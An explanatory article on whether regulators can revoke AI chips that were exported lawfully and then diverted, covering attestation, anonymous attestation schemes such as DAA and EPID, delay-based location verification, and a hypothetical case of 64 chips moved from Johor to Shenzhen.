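# Revoking a diverted AI chip whose attestation key was never compromised

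## A genuine chip in the wrong place

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, administers these restrictions and can set conditions on where a chip goes, who uses it and for what purpose. A chip is diverted when it is exported lawfully under such conditions and then reaches a place or user they prohibit. A diverted chip is still the genuine chip that the exporter shipped, and nobody needs to have tampered with it.

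AI chips can be diverted at many points in the chain of sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from a chip designer such as NVIDIA, from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, or through a few large distributors and the many small resellers behind them. The next owner can resell the chips or wire them into a larger cluster. NVIDIA and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places where the risk of diversion is high. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification on exported AI chips.

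Inspectors cannot confirm where a chip is by sight alone. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, inspectors saw non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while the real machines were already in China. Stickers are easy to copy, but a replica cannot provide the cryptographic proof of identity that a working chip can. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for screening, then request this proof from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

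### How a chip proves what it is

An attestation is a statement about what a chip is or what state it is in, which the chip signs with a built-in secret key called its attestation key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

A valid signature shows only that the signer holds some key. To tie the key to a real product, the manufacturer signs a certificate on it. This certificate is the chip's credential, and the manufacturer is the issuer, the party that admits a chip to the group of genuine chips. The verifier is whoever checks an attestation, such as a cloud customer about to entrust data to a rented machine or, in export control, an agency that wants to know where its licensed chips are. Revoking a chip makes its later attestations fail the verifier's check, usually through a list that verifiers consult.

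Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how this works on NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (graphics processing unit) that data centres use for AI. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the silicon during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, it measures its own security fuses, derives a second key pair from the measurements, and signs a certificate for that pair with the identity key. (Both secrets stay inside the chip, and "attestation key" can stand for the two together.) A verifier then proceeds as follows:

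1. It fetches a chain of five certificates that leads from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and replaces the root with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. If the chain passes, it requests the attestation report, a signed set of 64 records about the chip's firmware and configuration, and compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.

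The chip's identity is visible throughout attestation because its certificate belongs to that one device. The attestation result also identifies the device. NVIDIA's developer documentation page *GPU Claims* lists a "Universal Entity Id" among the result's fields.

### Attestation without a name

Anonymous attestation proves that the signer is a genuine chip in a group without revealing which one. The idea comes from personal computers, where a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), attests to the machine it is part of. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes three designs that fall short. If every TPM signs with its own certified key, all of its owner's transactions become linkable. If all TPMs share one secret key, nobody can tell them apart, but once an attacker extracts and publishes that key, nobody can tell a real TPM from a fake one. An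 intermediary could check each TPM's permanent key and certify a temporary one in its place, but it would have to take part in every transaction and could undo the anonymity by colluding with the verifier.

Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen designed, does not need the intermediary. The issuer certifies the chip's key once, when the chip joins the group. After that, the chip sends verifiers a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a secret key and the issuer's certificate for that key, without showing the certificate itself. The proof convinces the verifier of this and reveals nothing else. The industry body behind the TPM added DAA to its specification, and millions of chips have since implemented it, according to *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues.

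Intel's version is Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which adds stronger means of revocation. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) describes a scheme with four parties, which are the issuer, the verifier, the revocation manager and the chip. The issuer deals with every chip once, when it joins the group, so it can know whom it admitted. However, it never learns the chip's secret key and cannot recognise the chip's signatures afterwards. The verifier learns from a valid signature that a member of the group made it. The revocation manager keeps the lists of what verifiers must reject, but can trace an honest chip no better than the verifier can. Only the chip knows which signatures are its own.

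Benoy (2011), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, describes the trust model as "Trust No One", meaning that anonymity should survive even if verifiers collude with the issuer and the revocation manager. Benoy also distinguishes anonymity from unlinkability, which are easy to confuse. Attestations are anonymous if nobody can tell which of two members made a given one, and unlinkable if nobody can tell whether two of them came from the same member.

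The operator of an AI data centre might want anonymous attestation because a weekly report under a fixed identity shows the collector how many chips the operator has, when it adds more, and how often it replaces them. NVIDIA states in the privacy notice of its attestation service that it collects IP addresses together with certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. A Malaysian company might not want a foreign agency, or a supplier that also serves its competitors, to hold such a record. Camenisch and colleagues also give a security reason, which is that identifying data can help attackers. These motives are mostly conjecture, and no AI company seems to have publicly asked for anonymous attestation. The anonymity would also be limited, because it hides which chip signed the report but not the network address the report came from.

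The limited evidence on demand points the other way. Intel built EPID into its chipsets and processors, then dropped it from its newer Xeon Scalable server processors. Intel said it did this mainly because data-centre customers had moved to attestation with ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme without anonymity, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. On April 2, 2025, Intel shut down the EPID attestation service for SGX, its technology for protected computing on processors. The buyers who most resemble operators of AI clusters therefore left an anonymous scheme that was available to them. Their stated reason was control, so the move doesn't show how much they valued anonymity itself.

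No AI accelerator appears to attest anonymously today, and NVIDIA's attestation certainly identifies the individual chip. Anonymous attestation is therefore a design question about what a regulator would give up by accepting reports that don't identify the chip.

### What ordinary revocation is for

The basic way to revoke an anonymous chip requires its secret key. In DAA, as Camenisch describes it, every attestation contains a value

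$$N = \zeta^{f}$$

where $f$ is the chip's secret key and $\zeta$ generates a group in which nobody can feasibly work back from $N$ to $f$. The chip also proves that it computed $N$ correctly. Now suppose that an attacker extracts a key $\tilde f$ from some chip and publishes it. The revocation manager puts $\tilde f$ on a list. For each key on the list the verifier computes $\zeta^{\tilde f}$, and it rejects any attestation whose $N$ matches. This is private-key revocation, and EPID has it too. Anyone can run the same kind of test over old signatures, so a revoked chip loses its anonymity for the past as well, which Brickell and Li intend as a penalty.

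A diverted chip never gets onto that list, because its $f$ has not left the silicon and there is no $\tilde f$ to enter. The issuer cannot supply the key either, since it never received a copy during the joining procedure. EPID can also revoke a chip without its key, using a signature the chip made, but someone must first have such a signature and a reason to revoke the chip that made it.

Camenisch also mentions a test in which the verifier keeps $\zeta$ fixed for a while, so that the same chip produces the same $N$ each time, and grows suspicious of a value that turns up too often. (Intel offered EPID users a similar choice between a "random base", which made signatures unlinkable, and a "name base", which let a verifier tell whether two signatures came from the same signer.) This test catches a stolen key that is running in many copies at once, but not a chip that has moved to another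 country and still attests at its usual rate.

EPID authenticates the platform and not its user, and Brickell and Li deliberately left out revocation for devices that change hands. They write that in hardware authentication, a key needs revoking only if someone has extracted it from the device. If the device has a new owner or has been stolen, the key can stay in force "as it is a valid platform".

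This is right for the uses EPID was designed for, such as a server that hands out content-protection keys for media and must check that it is dealing with real hardware rather than a software simulator. A stolen graphics chip protects a film as well as one still with its first buyer. An export regulator, however, doesn't doubt that a shipped chip is genuine and cares about who has it and where it is, which EPID by design does not reveal.

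Brickell and Li admit that EPID's revocation method seems to require a lot of computation. They defend it partly by arguing that revocation will be rare, because extracting a key takes a physical attack on the hardware. Diversion requires only transporting the chip. A regulator who revoked chips for being in the wrong country would have to plan to revoke whole servers' worth at a time, and the assumption that revocation is rare would no longer hold.

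Benoy allows revocation not only when a key is compromised but also when a member leaves the group or others force it out. Diversion fits the last case well enough. But Benoy also points out that expelling a particular member requires connecting that member with something it did, which anonymous attestations are designed to prevent.

Work on location checks for AI chips has mostly focused on key extraction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls extraction the main security issue, since another chip with the key could pose as the monitored one. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising GPUs by small manufacturing differences, so that verification doesn't depend on a stored secret. Extraction is a serious threat, but a smuggler who only wants the computing power can leave the key in the chip and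 avoid the laboratory work of extracting it.

### Sixty-four chips in Shenzhen

In a hypothetical case, an exporter ships 10,000 AI chips under a licence for data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The chips are in 1,250 servers of eight chips each, a common configuration for NVIDIA's hardware. The licence requires every chip to send a signed report once a week with some evidence of its location, such as how long its reply takes to reach a trusted server nearby. Smugglers move eight of the servers to Shenzhen in one night. Nobody has opened a chip. All 64 attestation keys are intact, the credentials are valid, and any signature the chips make will verify.

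The regulator has to find out which chips are missing, and it has to act against them in a way that affects their new holder. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the other. The second is hard because the new holder decides whether the chips report at all. Camenisch notes that the host computer controls all of a TPM's communication with the outside, and a GPU in a server is in much the same position, so the holder can stop it from reporting by unplugging a network cable.

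The baseline is the identifiable attestation that NVIDIA's chips have today. If the 64 chips stop reporting and the rest report on time, the verifier holds 9,936 reports at the end of the week, each under a known identity. Comparing them with the licence records gives the 64 missing serial numbers. This doesn't show that the chips are in Shenzhen, since a power cut in eight servers would leave the same gap. But the regulator knows which machines to ask the operator about, and if the answers are unsatisfactory, NVIDIA can revoke exactly those 64 certificates. Identifying which chips to revoke therefore requires no cryptography beyond what the chips already have.

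The revocation may change nothing in Shenzhen. The check that Gu and colleagues describe runs on the verifier's side, for a user who wants assurance before sending confidential data to a GPU. The new holder has the servers in their own building, so they need no such assurance and can skip the check. Nothing in the attestation sequence switches off a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes denial of service from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing system addresses. Its examples include cutting off a tenant's network access and disconnecting the GPU's power, which no software can block. The exclusion is sensible for a cloud customer, because an attacker who unplugs the machine learns none of the customer's secrets. But the holder of a diverted chip can cut off their own machine in the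 same way to keep the chip from reporting, and benefits from doing so.

With anonymous attestation, the regulator also loses the list of the diverted chips' serial numbers. If the 64 chips don't report, the regulator cannot identify them by elimination, because the reports it does receive carry no identities to compare with the licence records. If they do report from Shenzhen, the verifier receives valid signatures that it cannot match to serial numbers. In the unlinkable mode, it also cannot tell which signatures came from the same chip. Even an ingenious method of recovering the serial numbers would, by itself, at most return the regulator to the baseline, where it has a list of the 64 chips but they are all still running.

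## What a location report can prove

The regulator in the Johor example wants each weekly report to carry evidence of where the chip is. It can't rely on the chip to state its own position, because a GPU has no position sensor and the computer around it could give it a false position to sign. Delay-based location verification uses the travel time of a message instead. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), first proposed this method for AI chips.

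### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the signature arrives, and checks that it is valid.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the message could have covered in that time.

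Because the number is new each time, the holder cannot have the chip sign answers in advance. A computer near the landmark cannot answer for the chip either, since it doesn't have the key. So the number must travel to the chip and the signature must travel back. The landmark times this round trip with its own clock, so the measurement doesn't depend on the chip's clock.

Write RTT for the round-trip time, $t_p$ for the time the chip spends processing the request, and $v$ for the speed of the signal. The distance $d$ between chip and landmark then satisfies

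$$d \le \frac{v\,(\mathrm{RTT} - t_p)}{2}$$

Dividing by two accounts for the message covering the distance twice. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s, or 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

That figure assumes that the signal travelled through ordinary glass fibre. A radio signal through air is faster, at nearly the speed of light in vacuum, about 300,000 km/s. A verifier who doesn't want to assume anything about the connection can use the vacuum speed and allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. This bound is looser, but it holds whatever equipment the chip's holder uses.

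The verifier should also subtract only the shortest processing time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracts 5 ms and the holder gets the chip to sign in 3 ms, the bound comes out 200 km too short at fibre speed. Subtracting nothing is always safe, but then every millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the bound. Anonymous attestation probably makes this worse, because an anonymous signature takes more computation than an ordinary one, and EPID's revocation checks add more.

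If a chip's reply to a landmark in Singapore takes 2 ms, excluding processing time, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark if the signal travels through fibre, or within 300 km if it travels at the speed of light in vacuum. This shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore in a straight line. A reply from there would take at least 26 ms through fibre, and about 17 ms even at the speed of light in vacuum. The 2 ms reply doesn't show that the chip is in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia, because a circle of either radius includes Singapore, most of Johor and some Indonesian islands.

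Export control often requires only checking that a chip is not in a restricted country. Brass and Aarne distinguish this from the broader problem of finding a chip anywhere in the world, which they think still has unresolved issues. They think a solution to the narrower problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

Ruling out China is easier, as the Johor example illustrates. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory to Singapore is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away. Light in a vacuum would take about 13 ms to make the round trip, so any faster reply rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. For a data centre 100 km from the landmark, the round trip through fibre takes 1 ms, which leaves about 12 ms for signing, router delays and an indirect cable route.

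### What a slow reply leaves open

A chip's holder can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the physical limit for the distance. The reply time therefore only sets a maximum distance between the chip and a landmark, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so the test can prove that the chip is near the landmark but not that it is far away.

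If the Singapore landmark receives a valid reply after 30 ms, the chip is within 3,000 km at fibre speed, or 4,500 km at vacuum speed. Shenzhen and Johor are both within that range. The measurement cannot distinguish a chip in Shenzhen from one in a Johor server that has a congested line or whose traffic detours through a distant exchange.

Ordinary connections vary enough for this to matter. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the reader an exercise with public ping tests, which measure round-trip times to cloud servers. From the Fraser Valley in British Columbia in September 2024, the post's author found Amazon's servers several times faster to reach than Microsoft's. The distance computed from Microsoft's times stretched across the Pacific. (The exercise multiplies the full round trip by the signal speed without halving it, so its distances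 are twice the bound given above.)

A verifier can shrink the circle by assuming typical internet conditions instead of the physical limit. Real traffic queues at routers and rarely takes the shortest path, so a given delay usually means a shorter distance than the formula allows. But the holder can exploit this assumption by using a more direct connection. If the verifier counts only 50 km for each millisecond of round trip, half the fibre limit, a reply that comes straight from Shenzhen over a private line in 26 ms would seem to come from within 1,300 km, closer than Hainan, and the chip would pass.

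Brass and Aarne warn that an adversary could avoid the usual delays by using dark fibre, which is cable capacity that doesn't carry public internet traffic. Signals on a private line still can't travel faster than the physical limit, so the wider circle based on that limit remains correct. A regulator who wants proof rather than an estimate has to accept the wider circle.

Location verification suits an operator who wants to show compliance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents it as a way for chip owners to provide evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted entities. Brass and Aarne likewise describe a tool that lets owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are, rather than one for monitoring owners against their will.

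Revocation requires evidence against a chip, and a slow reply only fails to provide evidence in its favour. The regulator could make a slow reply a breach of the licence by setting a time limit, for example that every chip must answer the Singapore landmark within 13 ms. It could then act without knowing where a slow chip is. However, an honest operator with a bad connection would also lose chips unless the regulator allowed repeated attempts and an appeal. The regulator would also still have to identify the slow chip.

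Brass and Aarne also propose watching for changes in response time. If a chip that used to answer in 3 ms starts taking 30 ms, somebody may have moved it. They concede that new cabling at the data centre or a shift in internet routes could cause the same jump, so they treat it as a reason to investigate. The comparison works only if the verifier knows that both replies came from the same chip, which it does with NVIDIA's present attestation but not with unlinkable anonymous attestation.

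Anonymity also rules out a second aid that Brass and Aarne recommend, a central registry listing each chip's buyer and declared location. They think a registry combined with timing would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state adversaries. But a verifier cannot look up an anonymous chip, so it can only apply one rule to the whole group, such as a maximum reply time for every chip under the Johor licence.

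### Accuracy, cost and blind spots

Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that far and back in about a third of a millisecond, and a small delay at a router or in the chip's signing can add that much.

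More landmarks make the location more precise, because a chip that answers several of them must lie inside all of their circles. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near jurisdictions with a high risk of diversion. The landmarks must be trustworthy, because an adversary who takes control of one can falsify its timings, and the physical limit does not protect against false timings.

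Published cost estimates differ. Brass and Aarne expect a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, and they cite Brass and Aarne as their source. The lower figure may describe a minimal anti-smuggling system and the higher one a full-scale network.

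Either cost is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two years of landmarks at the top of the range would cost about $55 per smuggled chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that smuggled over 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia, or roughly $37,000 per chip.

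Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The report assesses whether each way of locating a chip is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, the report's name for the delay-based method, met all four criteria. The methods that failed on security included video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and GPS.

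The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two that passed. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. The result is strong within the model, but running many scenarios doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how smugglers behave, and Feldgoise himself says the method has "serious limitations". According to the summary on its *Export Controls* page, CSET recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections added.

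Feldgoise says the main benefit is leads for BIS, which would investigate chips that the system flags outside their intended locations. He also expects the system to raise smugglers' costs, though he says it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. A lead can be based on much weaker evidence than a revocation, so the uncertainty of a slow reply matters less here. But a lead is most useful when it includes a serial number, because investigators can then use sales records to trace the chip to a buyer. A slow anonymous reply gives them a network address at most.

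Timing also cannot detect a diversion during shipping or warehousing, when the chip is switched off. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip can answer a landmark only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. If the smugglers had taken the eight servers from a warehouse in Singapore before the servers reached Johor, the 64 chips would never have sent a first report, and there would be no earlier reply time to compare with a later one.

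Some diversions don't involve a forbidden place. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company, or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. A fast reply to the Singapore landmark would look the same in both cases, however precise the timing. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That objection seems weaker, because the proposals need only an occasional timed message, and Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype that already works on NVIDIA's H100.

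NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing location verification based on communication delays to its own servers, and it plans to make its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026.

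### Proving that a chip is in Shenzhen

Timing can prove that a chip is in a forbidden place if a landmark is close enough to it. For example, if a landmark in Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen, receives a chip's reply in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km. All the land in that range is in China, so the chip is in China. This proof is as good as the one from the fast reply in Singapore and uses the same formula. Two landmarks outside China could in principle prove the same thing if their circles overlapped only on Chinese territory, but both would need replies nearly as fast as physically possible.

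The operator in Johor wants the fast reply on record, but the new holder in Shenzhen doesn't, and can prevent it by blocking the Hong Kong landmark or by delaying each reply until the circle is too wide to show where the chip is. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS periodically asks the exporter or the end user to start a check with the nearest landmark, so a smuggler would have to start the measurement that incriminates them. The Chinese authorities could also put pressure on whoever runs a Hong Kong landmark, which makes it more likely to be compromised.

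Instead of relying on timing, the chip or its server can report its own position. GPS is far more precise than timing, at about 3 to 100 m in most cases by Brass and Aarne's figures. But its signals may not be reliable inside a data centre, and they note that equipment costing as little as $200 can fake them. Positions worked out from nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers, accurate to about 50 to 500 m in most cities, have a similar record of manipulation. An intact attestation key doesn't solve this problem, because the chip's signature shows only that it signed the coordinates, whether or not they are true.

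Brass and Aarne think such methods are probably good enough for an adversary who is very worried about being caught, such as a closely supervised international company, but not for one with a real incentive to cheat. Someone holding a diverted chip in Shenzhen has that incentive and would report that the chip is in Johor. A report that gives Shenzhen is therefore more likely to come from a careless holder, or from someone else who has tampered with the position signal, than from a careful smuggler.

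An internet address is also weak evidence of location. In a case from October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at addresses that geolocation services place in China. The software gave each GPU's model and unique identifier to anyone who connected. *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Lava cautioned that such geolocation "is not definitive", because a proxy or tunnel could route traffic through China while the hardware sits elsewhere. Lava also said the finding did not establish an export violation. An investigator could trace the 32 identifiers to a buyer and ask where the machines are, but would still have no proof that any of them is in China.

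## Revocation triggered by a report from a forbidden location

Suppose that one of the 64 chips in Shenzhen answers a landmark in Hong Kong fast enough to prove that it is in China. The regulator then has a valid signature from a diverted chip, but not the chip's serial number. EPID's signature-based revocation can exclude the chip that made a given signature without anyone "opening" the signature, which means identifying its signer. *CACTI* (2020), a proposal for replacing captchas with attestation, explains that the signature itself is used to notify others that its signer is revoked.

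In Brickell and Li's example, an attacker extracts a chip's key but never publishes it. He uses it to obtain a content-protection key from a server, then builds the content key into a program for copying films. Someone who finds the program can trace the content key to the EPID signature that requested it, and the revocation manager can then exclude the signer. The algebra doesn't depend on the reason for revoking, so a regulator could use the same procedure for a chip in the wrong country.

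### How a chip proves that it is not on the list

Every EPID signature contains a pair of numbers $(B, K)$, which play the same part as $\zeta$ and $N$ in DAA, with

$$K = B^{f}$$

where $f$ is the chip's secret key. The chip picks a new random base $B$ for each signature, so $K$ is also different each time. Two pairs from one chip look as unrelated as two pairs from different chips. This rests on a standard assumption in cryptography, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which implies that nobody without $f$ can tell whether two such pairs share the same exponent.

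To revoke the maker of a signature, the revocation manager copies its pair onto a list. Let the list be $(B_1, K_1), \ldots, (B_n, K_n)$. From then on, every chip in the group must include in each signature a proof that

$$K_i \neq B_i^{f} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

This proof is zero-knowledge, like the proof that the chip holds a credential, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The chip that made a listed signature cannot give this proof, because the two sides are equal for its own pair.

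Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, give a way to prove the inequality for one listed pair:

1. The chip picks a random number $x$ and computes $U = B_i^{x}$, $V = K_i^{x}$ and $W = U^{f}$.
2. It sends all three to the verifier, with a proof that it used the same $x$ for $U$ and $V$, and the same $f$ for $W$ as for its own $K$.
3. The verifier checks this proof, and accepts only if $V$ and $W$ differ.

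If $f_i$ is the secret key behind the listed pair, then $V = B_i^{x f_i}$ and $W = B_i^{x f}$, which are equal exactly when $f = f_i$. The random $x$ prevents a verifier from linking an honest chip's signatures. Without it, the chip would have to reveal $B_i^{f}$, which would be the same every time it signed against that entry. Jeudy and Sanders (2026) explain this linking problem in *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation*, which presents a version of EPID designed to withstand quantum computers.

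(Taken alone, the three steps fall slightly short of zero knowledge. Brickell and Li show that the signatures they build from them still stay anonymous under the Diffie-Hellman assumption, and their 2010 scheme can use a strictly zero-knowledge proof instead.)

As an example with small numbers, suppose every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and the offending chip has $f = 3$. If it signed with $B_1 = 4$, then $K_1 = 4^3 = 64$, which leaves 18, so the list contains $(4, 18)$. If the chip picks $x = 2$ when it signs again, it gets $U = 16$, $V = 2$ and $W = 2$. The verifier rejects the signature because $V$ and $W$ are equal. A chip with $f = 5$ and the same $x$ gets the same $U$ and $V$, but $W = 6$, so it passes. Real schemes use numbers of about 256 bits to keep $f$ hidden.

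The chip needs one proof for each entry on the list, so the length of a signature and the computation needed to produce it grow linearly with the list. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a set of slides by Brickell and Li, gives a time of under 10 ms per listed signature and adds that the chip can do almost all of this work before it knows the message it has to sign.

### What the security definition promises

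Brickell and Li's 2010 definition has three requirements, called correctness, unforgeability and anonymity. Correctness concerns a chip that follows the protocol. Let $\Sigma$ be the set of all signatures such a chip has made, $\text{pRL}$ the list of revoked keys and $\text{sRL}$ the list of revoked signatures. Then

$$\text{the signature is valid} \iff f \notin \text{pRL} \ \text{ and } \ \Sigma \cap \text{sRL} = \emptyset .$$

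One listed signature is therefore enough to exclude a chip from every verifier that uses the list.

Unforgeability requires that an attacker who has extracted the keys of several chips cannot produce a new valid signature once the revocation manager has revoked all of those chips, by key or by signature. This guarantee is stronger than the regulator needs for a chip whose key is intact. It also prevents a smuggler from undoing a listing by extracting the listed chip's key and using it elsewhere.

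Brickell and Li define anonymity with a game. The attacker may act as the issuer and may learn some chips' keys. He names two chips whose keys he doesn't have and receives a signature from one of them, picked at random. The scheme is anonymous if he cannot guess the signer noticeably better than chance. He may not use a revocation list containing either chip's signatures for this test, or put the test signature on a list afterwards, because a chip's failure to sign would reveal the signer. The scheme therefore guarantees anonymity only for chips with no signatures on the list.

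### One chip from Shenzhen

In the Johor example, the Hong Kong landmark sends a chip a random number together with the current revocation list, which is still empty. The chip signs, and the reply comes back so quickly that the chip must be in or near Shenzhen. The landmark forwards the signature and its timing record to the revocation manager. In Brickell and Li's 2007 paper, a verifier who suspects a signer reports the signature along with "other physical evidences", and the timing record would count as such evidence. The manager checks that the signature comes from a member of the group and that the evidence is sound. It then adds the pair $(B_1, K_1)$ to the list, signs the new version and publishes it.

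A week later, a verifier sends the chip a new challenge with the new list. The chip computes $B_1^{f}$, finds that it equals $K_1$, and stops without signing. The verifier cannot distinguish this from a device that was never in the group and stopped responding. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar scheme for websites that want to block anonymous vandals. A blocked user likewise disconnects, and the website learns only that it has refused someone on its list.

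The regulator has excluded one of 10,000 chips but doesn't know which. It has no serial number to look up in the sales records, so it doesn't know who bought the chip or who resold it. It could learn the buyer if each buyer's chips formed a separate group, since a signature always reveals the signer's group. Brickell and Li suggest smaller groups, but only to keep the lists short, and they consider what the verifier learns this way a loss of privacy.

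The regulator also cannot pick out the reports the chip sent from Johor before the move. Each report contains a pair with its own base, and testing whether that pair belongs to the listed chip would require $f$. Checking the old reports against the new list doesn't help either, because each report proves only that its signer was absent from the list in force at the time. So the regulator cannot tell which week the chip left or which data centre it came from.

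Revoking one chip does not revoke the other 63, even those in the same server, because each has its own $f$. To revoke them all, the regulator needs a signed report from Shenzhen from each one. Once the first chip is on the list, any further valid report from Shenzhen that uses the new list must come from a different chip. If the regulator updates the list after each report, the number of entries therefore equals the number of diverted chips that have reported from Shenzhen.

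But listing them one at a time warns the holder. A chip can check the list and find out that it has been revoked, which Brickell and Li count as a privacy feature. A holder who sees the first chip fail can disconnect the other 63. The regulator could instead collect reports for a month and list them all at once, but then it could no longer count chips by counting entries. *In-Depth Explanation of Revocation*, in Intel's EPID software documentation, notes that several entries may come from the same chip.

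### Three conditions

A location report leads to an effective revocation only if all of these hold:

1. The chip reports at least once from the forbidden place.
2. The evidence of the location belongs to that particular signature.
3. The holder later wants the chip to attest again, to a verifier that uses the list.

The report has to prove that the chip was in a forbidden location, as would the fast reply to Hong Kong or a signed position that the holder did not falsify. A slow reply to the Singapore landmark is not enough, because the chip could still be nearby. One report with such proof is enough, even if the regulator recognises it only later. In the scheme by Tsang and colleagues, the website stores a ticket, their equivalent of the pair, from every visit, so that it can block a user long after they have disconnected. A regulator that keeps the weekly signatures could likewise list a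 signature from March after discovering in June that the Johor address that sent it was a relay for machines in Shenzhen.

Timing ties the evidence closely to the signature, because the signature is the reply that the landmark timed. Much other evidence of diversion comes without a signature. The revocation manager can only list a pair from an attestation, so it cannot use the 32 identifiers that Lava found or a photograph of a serial number in a Shenzhen server room. An inspector with access to the machine could make the chip sign something on the spot, but could then also read the chip's identity.

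The last condition is that the holder needs the chip to attest again. A listing prevents the chip from attesting, so a holder who never meant it to attest again loses nothing they need. The regulator receives no valid attestations, just as if the holder had unplugged the network cable.

Some diversions meet all three conditions. Suppose an operator in Johor replaces its hardware and sells eight servers to a broker without checking where they will go. The buyer in Shenzhen, who may know nothing of the export terms, installs them with the reporting software still running, and the chips report as usual the following week. If the buyer rents the machines to customers who check attestations before uploading their data, it needs the chips to keep attesting. It would lose those customers after a listing, provided that their verifiers consult the regulator's list. If the buyer has no such customers,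 the case meets the last condition only weakly. After a listing, the software keeps trying to report and failing, and the buyer may never notice.

An organised smuggler sends no report from a forbidden location. They disconnect the servers before the move, run them on a closed network and train their own models, which requires no attestation to anyone else. Thieves can do the same with chips stolen from a warehouse before their first report. If a prohibited company rents chips that stay in Singapore, the chips may attest every day, but never from a forbidden location. The method therefore works best on people who least intend to break the rules. It still has some value, because the regulator can stop a buyer who acted in good faith from relying on the chips, and may hear from that buyer when the attestations fail. It would probably not have stopped the smugglers who moved the 64 chips in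 one night.

### Listing the wrong chip

The regulator could also wrongly exclude a chip that never left Johor. Timing protects fairly well against this, since a false verdict would need a landmark that is faulty, dishonestly run or under someone else's control. Self-reported positions are riskier because someone with cheap GPS-spoofing equipment could in principle make an honest operator's chips sign coordinates in Shenzhen.

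The revocation manager can't easily catch such an error. In another of Brickell and Li's examples, a device registers a public login key with a bank in a signed message, and the matching private key later turns up in malware. Anyone can check that the two keys match, so people can accept the evidence without trusting the bank or the finder. A timing record, however, depends on the landmark's own clock. The manager can verify that the chip signed the random number, but not that the reply took 2 ms.

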